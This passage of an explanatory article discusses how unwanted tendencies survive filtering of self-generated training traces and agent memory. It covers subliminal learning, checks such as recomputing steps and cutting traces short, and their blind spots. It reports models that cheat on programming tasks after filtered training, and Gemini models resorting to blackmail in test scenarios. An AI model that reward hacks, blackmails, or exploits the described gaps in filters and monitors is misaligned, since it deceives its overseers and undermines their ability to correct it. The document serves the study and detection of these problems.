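The effect depended on the two models sharing a base model. A simplified version of Cloud and colleagues' proof shows why this matters. Suppose training has slightly changed the first model's weights by $\Delta$. This changes its output on a given prompt by about $J\Delta$, where the matrix $J$ describes how the output depends on each weight. If a copy of the original model learns to imitate the new output, its weights move in the direction $J^\top J\Delta$. Comparing the two movements gives

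$$\Delta \cdot (J^\top J\Delta) = \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

A small training step therefore usually moves the copy partly in the same direction as the first model, and never moves it in the opposite direction, whatever the prompt is about. The guarantee doesn't hold for a model with different starting weights, because its $J$ is different.

Self-training meets this condition because the same model writes the traces and learns from them. If training continues from the current weights, the model already has the tendency, and the filter fails to remove it. STaR instead retrains the original model in each round, so the traces could give it tendencies that only later versions had.

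A filter that checks only outcomes can also miss a tendency visible in the reasoning. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) used a prompt that encouraged a model to cheat on programming tasks. They removed every solution that cheated, then trained the model on the honest ones without that prompt. The model cheated more afterwards. They attribute this to the reasoning behind the honest solutions, because it mentioned cheating more than usual.

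An agent with a memory could recreate this experiment by accident. Suppose the false lesson about the orders page is in the agent's prompt while it works, and its developers later train the model on its successes with the lesson removed from the prompt. Those successes would include cases where the customer had so few orders that they all fit on the first page. Every answer in the training data would be right, but the reasoning would treat the first page as complete. A critic that read the reasoning closely might notice this error.

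More recent work from Google DeepMind suggests that tendencies can pass from one model to another despite filtering, even when the models have different initial weights. Its language model interpretability team studied two unwanted habits of Gemini models, doubting dates in 2026 and resorting to blackmail in test scenarios. The team trained a base version of Gemini 3 Flash on responses to 10,000 prompts. It picked up both habits when the responses came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not when they came from the training data of another model, Olmo 3. Because the two Gemini models have different initial weights, the team counts this as evidence against subliminal learning as the cause.

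The team then found that replacing bad examples worked much better than deleting them. When they used Olmo's responses instead of Gemini's for prompts that mentioned dates, the date habit disappeared, but dropping those prompts altogether hardly changed it. The same was true of role-play prompts and blackmail. In each case, the prompts made up only about 5% to 10% of the data. The team's explanation is that related behaviour in the remaining data makes up for the deleted examples.

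These results are preliminary, but they point to a weakness of any filter that can only accept or reject. For the shop's agent, removing traces that stop at the first page might do little good unless the developers also added traces that open the second page. Similarly, Zhu and colleagues found that correcting a false lesson in a text store helped more than deleting it.

### Checks that go beyond reading

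A program that recomputes the steps of a trace can catch written errors, such as the wrong product in the book problem. In Zhang's training experiment, about 34% of solutions with the right answer failed checks of this kind. But a program cannot check an assumption the model never wrote down, and it may pass steps that are each valid but don't justify the conclusion.

Yu and colleagues' sufficiency test can expose reasoning that is too vague to lead to an answer. They acknowledge that the test is lenient, since a reader may reach the answer even if the trace omits necessary steps. It also checks whether the trace supports an answer, not whether the answer is true. In the orders example, another reader would see the amounts of five March orders and also arrive at 410 dollars.

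Cutting a trace short is a better test for a hidden shortcut than reading the whole trace. Wang and colleagues stopped each trace at several points and recorded how often the model could already give an answer that earned the reward. A model that relies on a planted answer can give it almost immediately, while one that solves the problem needs most of its reasoning. They compared this test with having a larger model read the full traces, and scored both by F1, which combines precision with the share of shortcuts found. On maths problems, cutting traces short scored nearly 1.0 and reading them scored about 0.7. On programming problems, the scores were about 0.6 and less than 0.1.

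The test needs several extra answers per trace and some way to score them. A model may also answer early only because the problem is easy, so Wang and colleagues compared each score with the model's average before training. They knew which loopholes existed in these experiments because they had planted them. An agent's false belief is harder to detect with this test, since the agent may still need all its reasoning to find and add up the orders on the first page.

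If a tendency doesn't appear in the text, developers can find it only in the model's behaviour. Before and after training, they can test the model on new tasks where the suspected habit would cause a failure, such as totals for customers with 35 orders. This tests the effect of the whole batch of training data, so it can reveal a problem without identifying the traces responsible. The tasks also need to vary. In Cloud and colleagues' experiment, testing the trained copy on maths alone would have missed its harmful answers.

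| Check | Right answer, wrong method | Unmentioned shortcut | Tendency absent from the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputing steps | Catches false steps, but not lucky guesses | Only if the written reasoning contains an error | No |
| Giving the trace to another reader | Catches vague reasoning | Only if the written reasoning does not lead to the answer | No |
| Cutting the trace short | Can show that the reasoning was unnecessary | Often, in tests with planted loopholes | No |
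| Testing on new tasks | Yes, if the method fails there | Yes, if the shortcut fails there | Yes, if the tasks bring it out |

### What matters for memory and for training

An agent can pick up a wrong method from memory as well as from training, because it can copy a lucky guess that appears in its prompt. Shortcuts that a trace doesn't mention can also spread through memory if the store includes actions. For example, an agent that imitates the March trajectory will stop at the first page whether or not the trace gives a reason. But filtering a text store doesn't train the model to hide its shortcuts, because the weights don't change.

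Subliminal learning seems to require training. When Cloud and colleagues put the number lists in a model's prompt instead of training the model on them, it didn't acquire the preference. But if developers later train a model on its stored traces, as in the hybrid systems that Luo and colleagues describe, the traces could pass on hidden tendencies that they didn't pass on as text in the prompt.
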